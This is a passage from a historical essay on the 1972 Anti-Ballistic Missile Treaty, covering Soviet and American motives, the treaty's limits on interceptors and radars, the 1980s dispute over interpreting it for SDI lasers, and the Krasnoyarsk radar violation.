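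Some participants fit Maurer's categories less well. In August 1971 Packard supported limits on future types of missile defence, against the wishes of the Joint Chiefs, and Burr thinks his support may have decided the matter. If Packard had valued the treaty only as a pause, he probably wouldn't have wanted to restrict the technology he was waiting for, although the limits left room for research on land-based lasers. Burr also stresses that the delegation wrote much of the treaty, article by article, under Smith, who believed in the stability argument. The Pentagon's calculations explain why the administration was willing to sign a strict treaty, but they explain less of its contents.

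### What Moscow wanted

Historians know much less about the Soviet side. Maurer calls the evidence on Soviet motives "limited and mixed", and much of it consists of memoirs, American intelligence estimates and remarks that Soviet negotiators made to Americans. Those remarks call for some caution because the two Soviet officials who worked out many of the hardest points with Garthoff secretly wore recording devices at their meetings, so that the Soviet military could be sure they gave away no secrets.

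Fear of American technology is one plausible Soviet motive. Adler writes that Soviet leaders believed the Americans had a strong edge in the technological race and had noticed the arrival of MIRVs. In August 1970, CIA analysts thought the Soviets had cut back the Moscow system, probably because they recognised that a determined attacker could defeat it. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, however, recalled that the Soviet Union was making progress in missile defence while the United States had a huge advantage in offensive weapons, so Moscow first wanted to limit offensive weapons (Nazarkin 2021, in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*). Both accounts could be right if Soviet engineers were making progress but still trailed the Americans, though neither includes the internal Soviet assessments that would settle the matter.

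Cost was another Soviet reason for signing. Kosygin had complained about it in 1967, and Adler lists savings for the civilian economy among Moscow's motives. Moscow also wanted to avoid a faster race in ICBMs, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). This resembles the American argument about arms races, but the Soviets could have reached the same conclusion from cost alone, without any theory of deterrence.

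The Soviet leaders also wanted the United States to recognise them as equals. This would explain why they rejected every unequal offer, whatever they thought of missile defences. It explains the companion agreement on offensive weapons less well, because that agreement left them with 1,618 ICBMs against 1,054 American ones. The US Department of Defense, in its official history, explains the higher Soviet ceiling as compensation for the American lead in warheads, accuracy and MIRVs. Moscow did not always ask for equal numbers of defended sites either. In early April 1972 it sought two missile-field areas to the Americans' one, arguing that its fields held fewer missiles.

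All of these motives favored signing, and so did the Soviet Union's right to keep its Moscow system, so the signature alone cannot show which mattered most. None of them required Soviet leaders to believe that leaving their own population undefended made the world safer.

### Did Moscow learn the American theory?

There is some evidence that the Soviets did come to believe it. When the talks opened, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans he was worried that missile defences were destabilising. On 30 November 1971 his colleague Aleksandr Shchukin proposed that the treaty explicitly rule out defending a country's whole territory. Smith told Kissinger that this was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the "theory of mutual deterrence". His delegation had also considered that the Soviets might want a broad statement of principle in place of the detailed limits on radars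 and future systems that the Americans were seeking. Still, Soviet officials were at least speaking very differently from Kosygin, who had argued less than five years earlier that perfect defences would bring peace.

Adler explains the change as learning, which he attributes to an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts on a policy question who share beliefs about how the world works and what governments should do. American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control in the late 1950s, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and Soviet experts and officials gradually took up parts of it. Scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences. At the conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. From 1965 Soviet and American specialists also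 met in what became known as the Doty group. The group's *Analysis of Alternative ABM Limitations in SALT* (1970) weighed a defence of Washington, a defence of several Minuteman fields, a freeze on the Moscow system and a complete ban, much the same options the negotiators were considering.

Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in talks on offensive weapons, supports part of this account. He recalls that Moscow at first believed that "defense is moral and offense is immoral", but that American arguments eventually got through to Soviet leaders. He was writing half a century later, after spending part of his career defending the treaty. He also describes the result as a compromise in which each side got talks on the weapons it most wanted to limit, which sounds like bargaining as much as persuasion.

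Other historians doubt that either government was convinced that mutual vulnerability would last. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, found from American and Soviet archives that neither capital ever had a clear or constant consensus on this. Both kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability by building new weapons or changing their strategy. According to the *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution That Failed*, Brendan Green similarly found that American policymakers between 1969 and 1979 did not believe the two countries had reached a nuclear stalemate. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* summarises his argument that if a stalemate is fragile, a government can rationally compete for an edge that might help it in a crisis or reassure its allies. Kissinger's memo of May 1969 is a good example of this thinking.

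These findings weaken the textbook account more than they weaken Adler's. He described the American experts as several factions with some common ground, and did not claim that everyone came to agree. His own list of Soviet motives includes technology, money and parity. The experts' influence is easier to trace in the Senate than in the Kremlin. In Maurer's account, the Pentagon accepted strict limits only because Congress would not pay for Safeguard, and the scientists' public opposition was one reason Congress refused. The scientists therefore changed what Laird wanted from the talks without converting him to their theory.

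Adler argues that rivals need some common understanding of which weapons are dangerous before they can agree to limit them. This understanding can start with experts in one country and spread, but that takes time. An American official first suggested to Dobrynin in January 1964 that both countries forgo large missile defences, and the treaty was signed more than eight years later.

In Maurer's account, a treaty requires less agreement. Each government needs only enough people who prefer the treaty to what they would probably get without it. The two governments do not have to share a theory of stability, and neither do the officials within each government. Such a treaty may be possible sooner, but it is also easier to lose, because some of its supporters may be waiting until they can do better by leaving.

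The American records support Maurer on this question, but the Soviet records are too sparse to settle it. A shared theory does seem to have helped the two governments choose what to limit. Kosygin had seen no sense in restricting defences while offensive weapons multiplied, and it took a year and a half of talks, until May 1971, for the two governments to agree to concentrate on missile defences first.

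## What the treaty banned, and the dispute over new technology, 1972–1993

The treaty's negotiators limited missile-defence launchers and radars, which satellites could photograph, and flight tests, which other sensors could follow. They did not limit how well a defence would perform in a war, because that depends on computers, crews and enemy tactics, which no foreign government could inspect. They covered weapons that nobody had yet built in one awkward sentence, which the Reagan administration interpreted in 1985 quite differently from how the Nixon administration had explained it to the Senate.

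### One ban and the rules that protect it

In Article I, the treaty's central promise, each country undertook not to deploy ABM systems for a defence of its territory and not to "provide a base for such a defense". The second commitment guarded against breakout, in which a country moves from compliance to a militarily useful forbidden capability before the other side can respond. A country might first build the slow parts of a national defence, such as the radars, and then quickly add the interceptors. Most of the other articles ban some version of that plan or make it easier to detect.

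Article III, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, banned ABM deployment except in two areas, one around the capital and one at an ICBM field. Each area had a radius of 150 kilometres and could hold up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. The centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence.

A country with both sites could therefore have 200 interceptors. If an American first strike had destroyed nine in ten of the 1,618 ICBMs the Soviet Union was permitted, about 160 would have survived, fewer than the number of interceptors allowed. The limits on location thus mattered as much as the limits on numbers. Because the American interceptors were confined to two areas, Soviet planners could have aimed the surviving missiles at cities the interceptors couldn't protect.

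Launchers are much easier to count by satellite than spare interceptors in a warehouse. Article V therefore bans launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time and systems for reloading them quickly. An agreed statement also bans interceptors that carry several independently guided warheads. Without these rules, 100 launchers could have intercepted as many incoming warheads as several hundred.

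Article V also bans developing, testing or deploying ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile equipment on land. A country could store mobile equipment and quickly spread it across its territory, and a system in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the official notes to the treaty, the American delegation took the ban to rule out any launcher or radar that was not a permanent, fixed type. In April 1972 the Soviet delegation replied that there was a "general common understanding" on this.

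The treaty did not limit research, because nobody could have checked what scientists did inside laboratories. The American negotiators understood "development" to begin when a prototype left the laboratory for field testing. The Soviet negotiators appeared to accept this definition, but the two delegations never put it in writing.

Anti-aircraft missiles caused more trouble. American analysts had already argued over whether the Soviet system near Tallinn could stop ballistic missiles. Article VI forbade each country to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty did not define that phrase, but the American delegation listed the signs it would look for, such as a flight test against a target that moved like a long-range missile, or a test at an altitude too high for shooting down aircraft.

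Two more articles dealt with places where a country might hide a larger system. Each side could have no more than 15 launchers at its test ranges, and neither could place ABM equipment in another country or give it to one.

### Measuring a radar

The drafters took particular care over radars. A large radar takes years to build and is hard to conceal, so starting work on many of them would have given early warning that a country was building a nationwide missile defence. But the drafters could not simply ban powerful radars, because both countries also needed them to detect an attack, follow satellites and watch each other's missile tests.

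The negotiators limited a radar's "potential", its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. Power determines how much energy the radar sends out, and area determines how much of the faint echo it collects, so their product roughly measures how much sky the radar can search for small, distant objects. Agreed Statement F banned phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, if their potential exceeded three million. It exempted ABM radars at permitted sites and test ranges, early-warning radars, and radars for tracking objects in space or verifying treaties.

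PAVE PAWS, an American early-warning radar, shows how the calculation works. Each of its two faces is 22.1 metres across and emits 145.6 kilowatts on average, according to Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012). The figures for one face are:

- area: π × 11.05² ≈ 384 square metres
- potential: 145,600 × 384 ≈ 56 million

That is more than 18 times the threshold. Using average rather than peak power matters because the transmitters reach about 580 kilowatts at peak but, as the National Academies explain, emit for at most a quarter of the time. Engineers would have had to shrink the face to about five metres across to bring the potential down to three million at the same average power. A satellite photograph would show the difference in size, but outsiders would still have to estimate the power.

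The threshold equalled the potential that Agreed Statement B assigned to the smaller of the two large radars allowed at an ICBM site. The American one was in North Dakota, and each of its faces was about 13 feet (four metres) across, according to the Bell Laboratories history *Missile Site Radar*. At that size, an average power of about 240 kilowatts gives a potential of three million. Outside the exceptions, neither country could therefore build a phased-array radar more capable than one designed to direct interceptors.

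PAVE PAWS was legal because Article VI allowed new early-warning radars on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there sees little of the country behind it, so it is badly placed to follow warheads down to their targets, and it is exposed to attack. The drafters still had good reason to worry about such radars. Mostly Missile Defense's *New S-Band Missile Defense Radars in the Pacific* (2019) notes that upgraded early-warning radars, with faces of 384 to 515 square metres, later became part of the American national missile defence.

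The exception for tracking objects in space was weaker because it depended on a radar's purpose. Photographs can show a radar's location, size and orientation, but not its intended use. The Soviet Union later used this exception to defend the radar it built at Krasnoyarsk in breach of Article VI.

### Checking, revising and leaving

Under Article XII, each country used its own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, known as national technical means, to verify the other's compliance. Neither had a right to inspect sites on the ground. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or use deliberate concealment against them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

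Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions in private, exchange information voluntarily and discuss amendments. The commission also filled gaps in the treaty's text. Its *Agreed Statement* (1978) defined testing "in an ABM mode" by events that the other side might observe. A radar met the definition, for example, if it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit. The statement also settled a disagreement about test ranges. In 1972 the Americans had listed only one Soviet range, at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The two governments now agreed that the Soviet Union had also had one on the Kamchatka Peninsula when it signed the treaty.

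The commission used the radar threshold again for equipment that measures weapons tests. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (Buchheim, 1978) records an understanding that phased-array radars for this purpose could exceed the threshold of three million only at ABM test ranges.

By 1974 neither country had built its second permitted defence. They gave up the right to do so in a protocol signed on 3 July 1974, which entered into force on 24 May 1976. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of a missile field in North Dakota. Each could switch sites once, dismantling the old defence and building at the other permitted location, but it had to give notice during a treaty review year, which came every five years. The first review year began in October 1977, after the United States had shut its only site. *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994), an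 American government fact sheet, records that the site operated for a very short time and had been inactive since 1976.

Article XV allowed a party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to explain those events in the notice. A nationwide defence with large radars takes much longer than six months to build, so the other side would still have had years to respond.

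On 9 May 1972, Gerard Smith said for the American delegation that American supreme interests could be at risk if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, and that risk could be a ground for withdrawal. Five years after the treaty took effect they had no such agreement, but at their first formal review, in autumn 1977, they concluded that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

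### Lasers and Agreed Statement D

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme that followed Reagan's 1983 speech, included lasers, particle beams and weapons in orbit. The treaty's drafters had foreseen that new technology might replace interceptors, launchers and radars. In Agreed Statement D, the parties said that if ABM systems "based on other physical principles" were created, specific limits on them would be subject to discussion in the commission and to agreement through the amendment procedure.

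The dispute was over whether that sentence added to the ban in Article V or exempted new technology from it. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty authorised the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts, and that "only deployment is foreclosed." In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that this interpretation had emerged while officials were exploring how far SDI research could go.

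People called the newer interpretation the broad reading and the older one the narrow reading. The two differed mainly over whether the treaty allowed testing new technology, such as a laser built to destroy missiles, in space or on other mobile platforms.

| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Allowed | Allowed |
| Field tests of a fixed laser on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed |
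| Tests of a laser in orbit | Banned | Allowed |
| Deployment | Banned unless the parties amend the treaty | Banned unless the parties agree on limits |

The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* described a third view, that the treaty allowed even deployment. Agreed Statement D gave this view some support, because it provided for discussion of future limits without repeating that deployment was forbidden in the meantime.

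Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued for the broad reading. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took this list as the definition, so in his reading the ban in Article V covered nothing else. He also argued that the parties would not have needed Agreed Statement D if the main articles already covered lasers. In that statement, the parties plainly expected new systems to be created, and Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, wrote that both governments understood creation to include development and testing.

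Reagan gave another reason in a secret 1985 White House directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*. He wrote that the earlier American view had "reflected more our hopes" than what the two countries had actually agreed, and that Soviet negotiators had resisted it. If Moscow had never accepted the narrow reading, the United States would have been restraining only itself. *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a paper defending the broad reading, called it "tragically ironic" that the United States might hold back SDI even when Soviet violations were serious enough to justify ending the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* added that technologies developed since 1972 had to be tested before anyone could judge whether new defences would work.

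Defenders of the narrow reading had good textual arguments. Article II first defines an ABM system by its function, as any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and only then lists the equipment. Garthoff had proposed the word "currently" in December 1971 so that the list would not exclude future devices. His Soviet counterparts accepted it and told him that some members of their delegation had strongly objected.

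Agreed Statement D also made sense on the narrow reading. It began by referring to Article III, which covered fixed sites on land. The United States had a secret programme on fixed lasers and wanted to keep testing them, so the drafters needed a rule for systems that a country could legally develop but not deploy. The negotiators had also settled the statement before they finished Article III, so it was not redundant at the time.

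The evidence of what Moscow had agreed to was less clear. In September 1971 the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov accepted that Article V covered "any type of present or future components". According to the Office of the Historian, Nitze later argued that Karpov might have meant only future versions of the old technology. But in June 1985, four months before McFarlane's interview, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in *Pravda* that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers and beam weapons. The Soviet government was therefore publicly accepting the narrow reading before Washington abandoned it.

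Nitze doubted that the change was worthwhile. In *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after the broadcast, he called the legal question ambiguous but noted that the narrow reading allowed the whole planned SDI programme, which would cost $26 billion over five years. He also warned that reading single sentences in isolation could help the Soviet Union. Agreed Statement F, taken alone, exempted space-tracking radars, so the same method would weaken the American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar.

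On 11 October Reagan called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one. Secretary of State George Shultz announced this compromise after European members of NATO objected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan insisted on the freedom to test under the broad reading, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to keep SDI in the laboratory, and the talks collapsed.

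### Senator Nunn's rebuttal

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* records that early in 1987 Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, asked Reagan to deploy a first phase of SDI as soon as possible and to restructure the programme under the broad reading immediately. News of the discussions leaked, and Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned Reagan of a constitutional confrontation. Nunn then published three studies of how the treaty should be interpreted.

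Nunn examined the negotiating record, but his strongest evidence came from the Senate's 1972 hearings. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, had said in a written answer about lasers that the treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems but allowed countries to develop lasers for fixed sites on land. Senator James Buckley, one of two senators who voted against the treaty, had opposed it because Article V would stop the United States from testing a laser defence in space. He would have had no reason for that objection if he had read the treaty as Sofaer did.

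Sofaer first claimed that these hearings supported the broad reading, then withdrew the claim and blamed young lawyers on his staff. By May 1987 he accepted that some Nixon officials had implied the narrow reading, but still maintained that the text and the negotiations justified the broad one. He also argued that what officials tell the Senate about a treaty binds later presidents only under strict conditions. Nunn replied that senators would then have to write every important explanation into their formal consent, and that treaties would fail under that burden.

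This part of the argument concerned American law more than international law. Nunn could show what the Senate had approved without proving what every Soviet negotiator had believed. Congress sided with him in late 1987 by barring SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading. In 1988, when the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it added a condition requiring presidents to follow the interpretation that the president and the Senate shared at the time of approval.

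### When a device becomes a component

Even people who accepted the narrow reading had to decide when a new device became an ABM component. John Rhinelander, former legal adviser to the American negotiators, told Nitze in early 1987 that this was the real issue. He gave the example of the Airborne Optical Adjunct, a sensor carried on an aircraft. The negotiators had distinguished adjuncts, which merely assist a radar, from devices "capable of substituting for" one, and only adjuncts were legal on an aircraft. Rhinelander thought this sensor was close to the line, and a photograph of the aircraft would not have shown which side it was on.

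The Federation of American Scientists found the same difficulty throughout SDI. The planned tests were legal on a permissive reading of the treaty, because the devices would not show a real ABM capability, but many of them broke the treaty on a stricter reading. The Pentagon also looked for tests that the treaty's wording did not cover. In one plan, a rocket would carry a weapon or sensor into space from a fixed launcher at a test range. The device would operate while falling back to Earth and never enter orbit, so officials could argue that it was not "space-based".

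An interceptor launched from space that steered towards a target's heat or ultraviolet light looked like exactly what Article V prohibited. According to the Office of the Historian, the Pentagon's civilian leadership argued that its guidance counted as a new physical principle because it did not use radar. Supporters of the narrow reading replied that militaries had used heat-seeking missiles against aircraft long before 1972. Rhinelander defended the narrow reading, but he told Nitze that destroying a target by collision could properly count as a new principle. Yet Nitze, the only American negotiator of the treaty who had come to support the broad reading, argued on another occasion that the physics of these interceptors was already understood in 1972. The commission had noticed the problem in 1978 but postponed it, agreeing to discuss interceptors without radar guidance if either country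 built them.

The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov suggested to Nitze that they copy the radar rule. They would set a threshold for each kind of laser, allow testing of devices below it, and agree on what counted as an ABM test for devices above it. This was probably the most practical solution, but the negotiators could not have used it in 1971. They had based the radar threshold of three million on a real radar, but they had no missile-killing laser to measure. The American delegates were also under orders not to say which new technologies they had in mind, because the laser programme was secret.

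The drafters therefore had to choose between two imperfect methods. A definition based on function can cover inventions nobody has imagined, but it can leave unclear whether a particular device is prohibited. A measured threshold makes that clear, provided that people already know which measurements matter. The drafters used a functional definition for future systems and left the commission to add numerical limits later. Each addition needed both governments' consent, and in the 1980s one wanted fewer limits on new technology while the other wanted more.

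In July 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration returned to the narrow reading, reversing what *Clinton Kills Star Wars, Strictly Interprets Treaty* (Roanoke Times, 1993) called an eight-year-old Republican policy. The letter to the Senate applied Article V's ban to ABM systems "without regard to the technology utilized" (quoted in Malamud, *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*, 1993). The relevant articles had not changed since 1972, so a later president could have reversed the policy again without negotiating.

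The letter did not settle where an ABM system ended and a defence against shorter-range missiles began. According to the 1994 fact sheet, both governments knew in 1972 that they were leaving this line undefined. Shorter-range missiles were spreading to more countries, and the United States wanted better defences against them. In late 1993, American and Russian officials in the commission began trying to define the line.

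## The Krasnoyarsk radar violation, 1983–1989

While the two governments argued about lasers that had not been built, they also argued about a large phased-array radar under construction in the middle of Siberia, which satellites could photograph. The radar became the treaty's best-known violation. American intelligence found it in July 1983, and the Soviet government agreed to demolish it more than six years later, in September 1989.

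### A radar in the wrong place

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved the next stage of its early-warning network, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002). The plan included several Daryal radars, each with separate buildings for transmitting and receiving. One was planned for a site near Yeniseysk, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It would close a gap in coverage to the north-east, through which American submarines in the Pacific could fire missiles.

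When American analysts first saw the site, the frame of the transmitter building was complete and workers had fitted antenna modules to about three-quarters of its height. Cloud hid the receiver building. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared the site with similar radars that analysts had watched being built, and estimated that construction had started two to two and a half years earlier, probably in the first half of 1981. Satellites had missed the site all that time, even though the receiver was to be 86 metres high. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* attributed this to cloudy weather and the long Arctic night.

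As an early-warning radar, the Krasnoyarsk installation broke both parts of Article VI's rule that new early-warning radars must stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. It stood about 760 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet border in that direction was 4,600 kilometres away, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, the instructions President Reagan approved for the American delegation to the treaty's 1988 review.

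### Testing the space-tracking claim

Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and Agreed Statement F allowed powerful phased-array radars anywhere for that purpose. Podvig writes that they had hoped calling it a space-tracking radar would avoid a conflict with the treaty. American analysts tested the claim by working out which part of the sky the radar was best placed to watch.

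The National Photographic Interpretation Center judged from the angle of the antennas that the new radar near Krasnoyarsk was for early warning. A radar works best straight out from its face, even if it can steer its beam. The Krasnoyarsk antennas pointed 20 degrees above the horizon, the same as those of the older Soviet early-warning radars. At that angle, the older radars could follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees. The Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to follow an object across the whole sky.

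Soviet representatives suggested that the radar's "electrical axis" would point at a different elevation from its face. The Americans answered that this did not change the design, which still suited a watch on the horizon. They also checked what the radar could see from its position:

- It could not follow Soviet spacecraft through launch or landing from the test ranges then in use.
- It could not track the first orbit of any satellite launched from Vandenberg, the American base in California.
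- Satellites in medium and high orbits would cross its field of view only infrequently, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track them.

Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked satellites too, since Soviet planners gave their early-warning radars space surveillance as a second job. But if a second job were enough to qualify for the exception, the Soviet Union could have put any early-warning radar anywhere, despite Article VI. Podvig concludes that this radar should have counted as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

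At least one Soviet official privately agreed. On 24 December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a reference note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. In the note, which George Washington University has published in translation, he gave the radar's purpose as covering the north-eastern direction of missile attack. He added that Soviet representatives had given the Americans numerous explanations about the control of space, which the Americans disputed.

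### Four hours at the site

On 23 January 1984, Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet noncompliance (Reagan Library, 1984). The administration then considered the radar "almost certainly" a violation, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a newspaper report in the CIA's archive. The following year, the administration dropped the words "almost certainly". Several prominent supporters of arms control agreed with the charge, including Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and Gerard Smith, who all criticised the Soviet government in print, as Michael Krepon recalls in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

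By 1987 people outside the two governments could examine some of the evidence. In April *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a satellite photograph from a Swedish company that appeared to confirm the American charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). In September the Soviet Union let three Democratic congressmen, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with four staff members and two scientists. They spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of concrete.

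The delegation reported that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), its members described a shoddy building at least two years from completion, without the reinforced walls they would expect in a missile-defence radar. The State Department replied that nothing the delegation had seen changed its view, and that the visit was conveniently timed for Soviet publicity.

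In *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman also concluded from the photographs that the buildings contained no transmitting or receiving equipment and that corrugated metal, which would block radar signals, covered the receiver's face. A French satellite picture from late 1986 had seemed to show a covering that radar waves could pass through. Some cables looked cut off, and Zimmerman could not tell whether workers were building, salvaging or mothballing the station. The Soviet hosts said construction was continuing, but more slowly than before.

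Zimmerman nevertheless rejected the delegation's legal argument that a radar that did not work was not yet "deployed". He replied that the treaty counts facilities under construction, and that the American definition of deploying was "to site or locate at a particular place". The second argument is stronger, because Article II's list of unfinished equipment refers to components of ABM systems, and the charge concerned an early-warning radar. His reading also suits the purpose of the rule, which would no longer give advance warning of a national defence if a breach began only when someone switched the radar on.

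### The counter-charge over Thule and Fylingdales

The United States was meanwhile replacing old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with phased arrays. Soviet officials called this a violation. Both sites were outside American territory rather than on its edge, and Agreed Statement F banned new phased arrays of that power, apart from listed exceptions.

Reagan's instructions for the 1988 review gave a detailed answer. The parties had promised in Article VI not to deploy such radars "in the future", so the promise did not cover stations that existed in 1972. The Americans argued that this exemption protected the sites as well as the radars then on them, and that replacing a radar did not count as deploying one. The treaty's drafters had wanted to keep powerful radars out of each country's interior, where they could help direct interceptors, and a radar in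 Greenland or Yorkshire did not defeat that purpose. The Soviet Union had also claimed a right to replace its own ageing early-warning radars with phased arrays.

Zimmerman thought the Thule radar was "almost surely" a violation, and he noted that the United States planned to build the new Fylingdales radar near the old one, not on the same spot. The treaty's wording leaves real doubt, because Article VII expressly permits each side to modernise its ABM systems, but no article expressly permits modernising early-warning radars. The American claim therefore relied on the treaty's silence about modernising them, though it fitted the purpose of the rule better than the Soviet defence of Krasnoyarsk did. The Soviet worry about what such radars could become was reasonable, since the United States later used upgraded early-warning radars in its national missile defence.

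Moscow tried several times to trade concessions on Krasnoyarsk for concessions on the American radars. In the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for complaints, it offered to accept the American radars if the United States accepted Krasnoyarsk. By January 1986, according to Papers Past's *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes*, it had offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States left the radars at Thule and Fylingdales as they were. In 1987 Soviet representatives suggested limiting Krasnoyarsk's electricity supply and allowing regular inspections to show that the radar could track only satellites. They also seem to have offered the congressional visitors a halt at Krasnoyarsk in exchange for one at Fylingdales, where building had not begun.

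Zimmerman thought the United States would give up little in that last exchange, because it did not badly need a new radar in Yorkshire. The administration refused every trade, arguing that its own radars were legal. Accepting a trade would have rewarded the Soviet Union for building a radar it had promised not to build.

### Pressure without a penalty

The treaty set no penalty for violations, and its commission could discuss a complaint but not rule on it. Article VIII, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, required each side to dismantle forbidden ABM systems "under agreed procedures", so even that remedy depended on the violator's cooperation.

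American officials disagreed about what to do instead. In 1985 some at the Pentagon wanted "offsetting violations", while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted Moscow to resolve earlier charges of noncompliance before the two countries signed any new agreement. No one had yet found any military damage. Kenneth Adelman, the agency's director, said, "Our security has not yet suffered because of Soviet noncompliance," and the Pentagon had not decided to ask for extra money in response.

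The argument came to a head in July 1988 over whether to declare the radar a "material breach". The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines this as the violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose. Under customary international law, an injured country that declares a material breach gives notice that it claims a right to suspend some or all of the treaty. The national security adviser, Colin Powell, sent Reagan a staff paper on the question in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*. The staff paper reported that all the agencies considered the ban on such radars essential, and that most thought this radar met the definition.

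Supporters of declaring a breach argued that if the administration could not name this violation, there was little hope of acting on less obvious ones. Twenty senators from both parties urged Reagan to make the declaration. Opponents pointed out that no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty and that the United States had no military response it wanted to carry out. They argued that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might look weak, and might also alarm Congress into passing laws to keep the country within the treaty, which could restrict SDI.

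Reagan's instructions for the review were a compromise. The delegation was to say that the United States would have to consider declaring a material breach if Moscow did not satisfy American concerns, and that the radar made new agreements on strategic weapons impossible. The United States wanted both buildings demolished and their foundations blown up. Washington was willing to consider other Soviet proposals, but the delegation was to reject any trade for the radars at Thule and Fylingdales and any offer merely to remove the equipment. After the review the Pentagon led a study of "appropriate and proportionate responses", due a week before the November presidential election, which made an early decision unlikely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

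Gorbachev first tried to keep the buildings by offering to turn the station into a space research centre with an international staff. Sources differ on when the work stopped. The July 1988 White House paper noted that Moscow already claimed to have halted it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* dates the halt to October.

In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the whole radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He said that dismantling it would save the treaty and open the way to an agreement on strategic arms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The United States had given up nothing at Thule or Fylingdales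 in return. Shevardnadze said Moscow now had the legal and moral right to demand an answer about those two sites. The Soviet Union demolished the station, which had never operated.

According to The Harvard Crimson (1989), Shevardnadze said that Gorbachev's government had needed four years to establish that the radar's location was illegal. He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders. But Katayev, an official in the party's central apparatus, had identified the violation from the radar's location and direction and written it down almost three years before Gorbachev and Shevardnadze admitted it. His note does not prove that either of them knew, but it makes Shevardnadze's account hard to accept in full.

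### A cheap site or a national defence

The more alarming explanation was that the Soviet Union was preparing to defend its whole territory against missiles. Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, said that radars like this one "constitute the foundation for any system of territorial defense". The Krasnoyarsk radar stood near important ICBM fields, and the twenty senators wrote that it would have about ten times the power of each radar planned for Safeguard, the American system of 1969. They also calculated that putting it so far inland reduced the warning time by at least six minutes, which made the location odd for an early-warning radar.

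The administration thought the radar and other Soviet activities together suggested that Moscow "may be preparing" a national defence. Soviet crews had moved parts of two smaller ABM radars from a test range to Gomel, in Belarus, where the treaty did not allow them. They had also reloaded an interceptor launcher in much less than a day.

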